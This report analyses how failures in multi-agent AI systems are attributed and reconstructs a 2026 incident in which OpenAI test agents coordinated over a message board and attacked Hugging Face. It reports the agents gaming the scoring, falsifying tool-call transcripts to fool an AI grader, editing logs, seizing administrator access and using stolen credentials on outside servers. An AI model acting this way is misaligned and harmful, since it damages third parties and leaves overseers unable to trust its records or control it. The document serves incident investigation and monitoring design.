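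To rerun the agents, the company must have saved their inputs, their versions and the files as they were, in addition to a readable log. It must use a copy of the archive, because a rerun could delete more real files. C belongs to another firm, so the company would need that firm's help or a stand-in for C.

Reruns can also succeed by luck, because a model may choose differently the second time. In *MASIF* (2026), rerunning failed attempts at maths problems with no change rescued 42.1% of them, and correcting the suspect step brought no clear further benefit. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), DoVer accepts a correction that works in two of three reruns. If a run had a 42% chance of succeeding anyway, a useless correction would pass that test more than a third of the time:

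```
3 × 0.42² × 0.58 + 0.42³ = 0.38
```

DoVer's best result, rescuing 49% of failures, came from the same collection of maths problems, so luck may explain a good part of it.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for luck by comparing each correction with a placebo, the agent's original action. It restores the run to the chosen step and lets the agent continue five times after the correction and five times after the original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The test used 62 failures by small models in a simulated retailer's back office, chosen because the agent tended to repeat them. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. There were five failures that none of the models could repair.

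The storage company could run this test with a corrected search by A. If the sales file survived all five corrected runs and none of the others, luck alone would produce that result only about once in 250 tests. If the file survived four corrected runs and one of the others, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. In that case, the company should run more tests before rebuilding anything.

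### Why people disagree about the answer

Benchmarks score methods against human labels, but annotators often disagree. Two annotators reading the same LongRCA log chose the same agent 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. In 38% of the pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. Experts settled these disagreements before publication, so the final labels should be better than these figures suggest. Even so, a score of 24% looks less poor when compared with the annotators' 40% agreement instead of a perfect score. Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed more closely, scoring 0.64 for steps on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

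In and colleagues had three experts mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16% of the marked steps, and just one expert marked another 56%. The experts received no guidance on what a correct run should look like, so a shared rule would probably have reduced the disagreement. In and colleagues conclude that the models are capable enough and scored poorly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accepted only one answer.

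Ma and colleagues rechecked 29 Who&When labels and found 14 of them uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine of these cases, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own possible mistake. In five, the problem was coordination between agents, such as an orchestrator giving a bad instruction and a subagent responding badly. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 7% of the uncertain labels and 53% of the others. Uncertain labels therefore explain many of the model's apparent mistakes, but it also missed almost half of the clear cases.

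Reruns don't always produce a single answer either. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, nine models corrected an email near the end of the run, which raised the agent's successes from one in five runs to four or five. Two others had the agent look up an order nine steps before the email, which raised its successes from none to three. The later repair was more reliable. Another model changed a refund just before the email, which made the outcome worse.

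A shortcut can also score well against the labels. Canale and Soulis cite a finding from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) that always naming the last step matches the label 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. In one set of runs from that study, the labels marked the point where the agent gave up, but GPT-4o tended to look for an early cause. Explaining the labeling rule to another model roughly doubled its accuracy, though it still did worse than always naming the last step. The shortcut is much less useful for repairs. When Canale and Soulis forced one model to correct only the last step, its score fell from 45 points to 28.

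#### Why naming the agent looks easier

Methods usually name the right agent much more often than the right step, partly because there are few agents to choose from. In LongRCA, always naming the agent most often at fault for each type of task would be right 40% of the time. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method scored 51%, only 11 points higher. Zheng, Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of Magentic-One logs but the right step in only 36%. Their percentages appear to come from about half of the benchmark, so they aren't comparable with CoLFA's.

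In the storage job, a developer who knew only that B caused the failure would still have to search 3,800 deletions and a request to C for the step responsible. They also wouldn't know whether to change B's instructions, its permissions or the list it received.

### Fixing a bug and assigning blame

A developer can use an attribution that is only probably right, because they can test the fix. Asking models from several companies to identify suspect steps is a sensible start. In and colleagues found that mixing model families matched the experts' rankings better than using one model repeatedly. Canale and Soulis found that corrections at the step most other models chose raised success by 48 points, compared with 31 for corrections elsewhere. The failures differed in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that agreement makes a correction better, but agreement is a reasonable guide to what to try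 first.

The developer should then look for a small correction, because a large change might itself solve the task without fixing the original mistake. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that tests changes to individual steps and keeps the smallest one that works. The developer also has to test the fix on other jobs. An instruction never to delete anything would save the sales file but wouldn't cut any costs.

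A fix can go somewhere other than the step where the decisive error occurred. A usage check before the deletion would probably have saved the file whichever agent made the first mistake. Error totals for each agent can also help when individual attributions are unreliable. In Who&When, all three original methods correctly identified the Magentic-One agent with the largest number of decisive errors, which is enough to decide which agent to work on over the next month.

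Assigning blame requires much stronger evidence. Suppose different vendors supplied A and B, and the company wants one of them to pay for the lost data. A method that finds the right step less than half the time is a poor basis for that claim, however convincing its explanation sounds. A successful rerun is better evidence, but it shows only that a different search by A would have prevented the loss. A different instruction from the orchestrator might also have prevented it.

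The company also has to establish what each party was supposed to do. If A's vendor said the tool lists files by the date of their last change, A worked as described and the company misused the result. If the vendor promised a list of unused files, A's search was at fault. The contract, the instructions and the record of permissions are more useful here than a score for each step. The engineer who let B delete files permanently without approval may also bear more responsibility than any agent, but the benchmarks allow only an agent as the answer.

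The company should choose its rule for deciding between causes before it blames anyone. At least two people should apply the rule separately to the original records. The accused vendor should be able to inspect those records and propose its own rerun. If the reviewers still disagree, the company should report that several parties could have prevented the loss.

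## Reconstructing an incident from logs: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The storage company has to compare the records of four agents. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, investigators had to use logs from several companies to reconstruct the actions of about 700 agents.

The agents were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit security flaws. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible, and agents given one often looked for ways to cheat. All the agents could install software from the same internal package store, and about 1,200 of them used it as a message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored. They ran commands on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories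 before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26: OpenAI's own technical report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

### What each side could see

Hugging Face's logs showed what happened on its own servers, but not who was behind it. The agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to another cloud company's customer and used it as a base for the attack. While stopping them, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from that sandbox. It published its reconstruction on July 27 as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary, which describes about 17,600 actions between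 July 9 and July 13 that staff matched with the platform's own logs. Hugging Face's replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact number as 17,613.

That is the number of actions Hugging Face could recover, and the total is unknown. The company was also lucky that the agents didn't erase the logs on a machine it didn't own, because those logs held much of its best evidence. Without them, it would have had to rely on its platform logs alone.

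The security company HiddenLayer found a smaller record. Its monitoring had copied two of the public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen data. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the copies include 510 of 544 stored objects. The uploads span less than nine hours of an attack that lasted about 108 hours. The copies are useful because they preserve the files themselves, whereas the other accounts mostly reconstruct events from logs.

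OpenAI had the records closest to the agents, and it shared two sets with the METR and Redwood investigators:

| Evidence | Amount | What it shows best |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's recovered actions | About 17,600 | Commands and their effects on Hugging Face |
| HiddenLayer's copies | 510 objects | The agents' tools and some of the stolen files |
| OpenAI's copy of the message board | 1.2 million entries, which made up over 70,000 messages and files | What the agents told each other |
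| OpenAI's transcripts | About 1,300 | Each agent's actions and reasoning |

The board had far more entries than messages because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Wijk and colleagues identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The full copy of that part of the package store had about 20 million entries, but the investigators and an OpenAI researcher found no sign of deliberate messages in the other 18.8 million.

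The transcripts show hundreds of agents dividing up the work. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's summary describes a single agent, which is understandable because most of the commands came through one sandbox.

Hugging Face also concluded that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled about 60% as mainly wanting information about the scoring and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't check these labels carefully, and most agents mentioned both aims. So Hugging Face was partly right, but it had to guess the motive from what the agents took because only OpenAI had their reasoning.

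### How the companies found they had the same incident

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe, and neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. On July 20, staff investigating the activity found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had saved in an account at a third company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

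The matching credentials alone were not conclusive. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too, and OpenAI doesn't identify the two that matched. But Hugging Face also reported that its evidence contained the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same account at the third company. An unrelated attack would be very unlikely to share all three.

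The match came a week after the attack ended. It depended on someone at OpenAI requesting a routine precaution and on the agents having left the credentials where OpenAI could find them.

### Rebuilding the times

OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not add them within the available time and computing budget. This made it hard to say which of two agents had acted first, so the investigators estimated the times themselves:

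1. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example because it ran a command that prints the date or received a web page with a fresh timestamp.
2. Software checked that each time was plausible and fitted the order of the transcript.
3. For actions between two known times, they assumed that every step took equally long.
4. For actions before the first known time or after the last, they extended the pattern from nearby times or used the run's approximate start or end.

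Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:50 at step 200. The method would place step 150 at 14:25:

```
14:00 + (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) × 50 minutes = 14:25
```

If step 120 was a 40-minute download, the estimate for step 150 would be about 20 minutes too early. The method therefore works best when an agent sees the time often.

To test this method, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the roughly 139,000 estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had another close by.

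A separate check compared the method's estimates with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. For ten actions where the agent had seen the time, the estimates were right to within seconds. For the other ten, which fell between such actions, they were right to within a few minutes. This is a better test because OpenAI's times came from another source, but ten cases can't rule out occasional large errors. If one estimate in ten were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still include no bad estimates about 35% of the time.

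The estimates also agree with the list of events in OpenAI's report. Wijk and colleagues place the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on July 10, and OpenAI gives 09:41. They place the first command an agent ran on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00 on July 11, and OpenAI gives 16:07. The two teams shared data and talked to each other, so this agreement is reassuring but not independent proof.

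More precise timestamps don't settle every disagreement. The reports agree on when an agent found the credentials, but one lists two credentials and the other lists 14. They also disagree on when the message board started, with OpenAI putting the first message at 16:01 on July 8 and the investigators putting the first message on the main board at about 23:00. The investigators found that the agent that started the main board had spent about seven hours creating test entries before it wrote anything for other agents, and that a smaller board already existed elsewhere in the package store. Exact timestamps don't determine which entries count as messages, and OpenAI may have counted one of those earlier entries.

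### Checking whether the transcripts were complete

The investigators also checked how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For nearly all the others, it found only the likely author, often because the transcript ended too soon or part of the run was missing.

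Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that their dataset contained a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, and that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of it. With a sample of 100, the first figure could be off by several percentage points. Both figures cover only what agents posted on the main board.

This kind of test had already changed the investigation. On their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

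OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them the transcript of every ExploitGym run from those days that mentioned the main board. They learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others, not a stage of some project as they had thought. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. They would have missed both facts if they had relied on the first 285 transcripts, and without the sampling test nobody outside OpenAI would have known how much was missing.

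### What nobody could recover

The larger dataset still had gaps. Each agent worked inside a container, an isolated software environment. These containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which also erased the recent part of the transcript. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could see messages from itself that it did not remember sending. An unknown share of the transcripts also ended while the agent was still running.

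The agents communicated in other places too, including outside services and Hugging Face's own datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in the package store. This estimate doesn't cover messages outside the store. The investigators found it consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully.

The copy of the board may be incomplete. OpenAI made it on July 20. A day earlier, agents had gained administrator access to the package store's servers, which probably allowed them to change or delete entries. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed. They had no transcripts from July 19, though, so they could not rule out a successful deletion.

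Agents had used the package store to communicate since May, but OpenAI replaced it on July 6, after a security problem, with a fresh copy that lacked the earlier messages. OpenAI preserved the old storage, so some of those messages may still exist. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those that had coordinated the attack. The investigators think an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. The attack faded soon afterwards, more than a day before Hugging Face locked the agents out, so most of the attackers may have stopped for a reason unrelated to Hugging Face's defences.

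The investigators could not fill these gaps by rerunning the agents, because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also prevented anyone outside OpenAI from testing whether the agents would have behaved differently if, say, all their tasks had been possible to complete.

### Falsified transcripts

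At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that an agent falsified. For these calls, the transcript shows a command that did not run as written or a result that the command did not produce. In one case, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

The agents were trying to deceive the test's scoring. Many had found a way to work out the right answer without solving the task. They expected another AI model to read their transcripts and reject such answers, so they wanted the transcripts to show a proper solution. In fact, OpenAI's scoring did not use the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that any agent wanted to deceive a human reader.

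All the falsified calls they found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents discussed them openly in their reasoning, which was also in the transcripts, and the preparations were visible too. The technique could make later actions look different but could not remove earlier ones. Many agents also edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately.

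The true share is probably higher than 7%. An earlier AI search for deception had missed the falsified calls, and the later search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. A skilful falsification would also be harder to find than a test that prints "SPOOFTEST". The investigators argue that if agents had hidden large changes, there should also be medium-sized ones, and they found none. The argument is good but assumes that agents would have progressed gradually and that the AI analysts would have recognised the medium-sized cases.

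#### OpenAI's statement about its logs

OpenAI's report seems to contradict these findings. It states that OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Yet the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators contain the false results.

The two accounts are compatible on the subject of graders. The scoring checked only the answer, so a false tool result in the transcript could not affect it. Neither report describes an agent changing an existing entry in OpenAI's main transcripts.

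For monitors, the answer depends on what they read. They may use a separate record that the agents didn't reach. Or OpenAI may mean only that its logging software accurately saved the false result it received. In that case, nobody altered the log, but anyone who read it would still be misled about what the agent had done. The investigators guess that a model checking the agents' work would have read the same kind of transcript as they did, which makes the second explanation somewhat more likely.

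Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's has a narrow meaning. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so they don't address the conflict. OpenAI could resolve the conflict by explaining which record its monitors read and showing the monitors' results on the 96 transcripts.

### Investigating with AI

No group of people could have read this material in time. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was two million, or about 1.5 million words, one person would need roughly 68 years of full-time work to read all 1,300:

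```
1,500,000 words ÷ 240 words a minute   = about 104 hours per transcript
104 hours × 1,300 transcripts          = about 135,000 hours
135,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year     = about 68 years
```

The METR and Redwood team had six days at OpenAI. They used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed subagents, and spent about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to warn them.

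Hugging Face had done something similar a month earlier. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The METR and Redwood team ran into similar filters, which OpenAI switched off. Most companies can't ask for that, so Hugging Face's advice to choose and test a suitable model before an incident is sound.

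The AI analysts saved time, but they wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't put the most important findings near the top. The investigators had too little time to read much of the analysis from several of the 12 searches, including those on team structures and large joint projects.

The analysts also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A classifier could not reliably tell messages about falsifying transcripts from messages about tricking the scoring directly, so the team merged the two categories in its charts.

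Some errors favoured the agents under investigation. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent description. The first AI analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the agent had approval from the message board, though that approval came from other agents taking part in the attack.

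The choice of model made this worse. GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the attacking agents, so the team was asking a model to judge copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied, but they say they might have missed one. Hugging Face used a more independent model, though only because the filters had ruled out its first choices. The METR and Redwood team could have reduced the problem by giving a sample of transcripts to a model from another developer. An open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own computers, so no confidential material would have left them.

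The team's figures for coverage and timing are therefore fairly reliable, but its accounts of motives and of individual agents are less so. A person can check an AI analyst's claim that a particular action wrote a message by looking at that action, but would have to read much of the transcript to dispute a claim that an agent mainly wanted to learn about the scoring. The investigators say their own impressions probably picked up some of the analysts' biases. They also think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

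### OpenAI's control over the investigation

The investigation was independent in that METR took no payment and wrote its own conclusions, but OpenAI controlled much of what METR could examine and publish.

OpenAI limited the scope to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded both the earlier message boards and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also left out what arguably matters most to anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI with the next model: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

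The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on its staff to select and export the data. OpenAI said the transcripts were complete apart from technical losses, and the investigators saw no sign that anyone had removed anything. In early August, the investigators proposed collecting a much broader set of data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting more would take time, and it changed its mind only after the sampling test showed how much was missing.

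OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30, so the team had to paraphrase the rest. Some redactions prevent readers from checking a result. For example, the investigators first calculated that container resets had erased 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the board, then lowered the estimate to between 3% and 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change to protect its intellectual property.

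Wijk and colleagues address some of this in the report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also admit that, when drafting and redacting the report, they took into account that it might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They still stand by their findings, and they praise OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering their questions during its own investigation.

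This unusually frank admission is a reason to trust the report's figures more than its tone. A team that wants to be invited back has little reason to invent a coverage figure, but it may choose gentler words. OpenAI also did more than the agreement required. It had planned a two-day visit, and if it had stopped there, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the activity. A future agreement should give investigators the right to test whether their data is complete, and to get more if it isn't, before anyone knows what the missing records contain.

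### Records that would have shortened the work

Much of the investigators' effort went into recovering facts that ordinary software could have saved at the time:

| What the investigators had to do | Record that would have made it unnecessary |
|---|---|
| Estimate when each action happened | The time of every tool call |
| Search 1,300 transcripts for the author of a message | An identifier for the agent's run, saved by the package store with every entry |
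| Estimate how much the resets had erased | A copy of each record, sent to another machine immediately |
| Guess why many agents stopped together | A final record for each run, with the reason it ended |
| Look for signs that agents had altered the board | Regular copies of the board, stored where agents couldn't reach them |

Each agent needs its own credentials for investigators to identify the run behind each log entry, but until early July many of OpenAI's research agents shared one login for the package store.

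Detecting falsified tool calls requires a second record of what each command did, kept by a system the agent can't control. Some agents had gained full control of the machine running their container, so a recorder on that machine would not have been safe. A service outside it, such as the package store or a network gateway, could have recorded the requests it received. Software could then have flagged any transcript that didn't match those records, without needing an AI model to search for the word "spoof". This check would not catch a false result from a command that sent no requests outside the agent's machine.

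OpenAI also needed to connect observations its own staff had already made. It reports that an internal team saw an agent using a message board around May 26. On June 27, security staff linked suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and to another message board in the package store. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. But the people leading incident response did not understand how important the message board was at the time, and the tests resumed on July 7. A single case file for the package store, with every earlier alert attached, would have given them a much better chance of seeing the pattern before the attack began.

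The two companies could also have discovered the link between them sooner. Hugging Face's July 16 announcement left out the hostnames and accounts in its evidence, with good reason, since the investigation was still under way. But when OpenAI made contact the next day, the two security teams could have exchanged these details privately, with hashes in place of any credentials. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname of OpenAI's package store, OpenAI would have recognised it at once, two days before its own alert.
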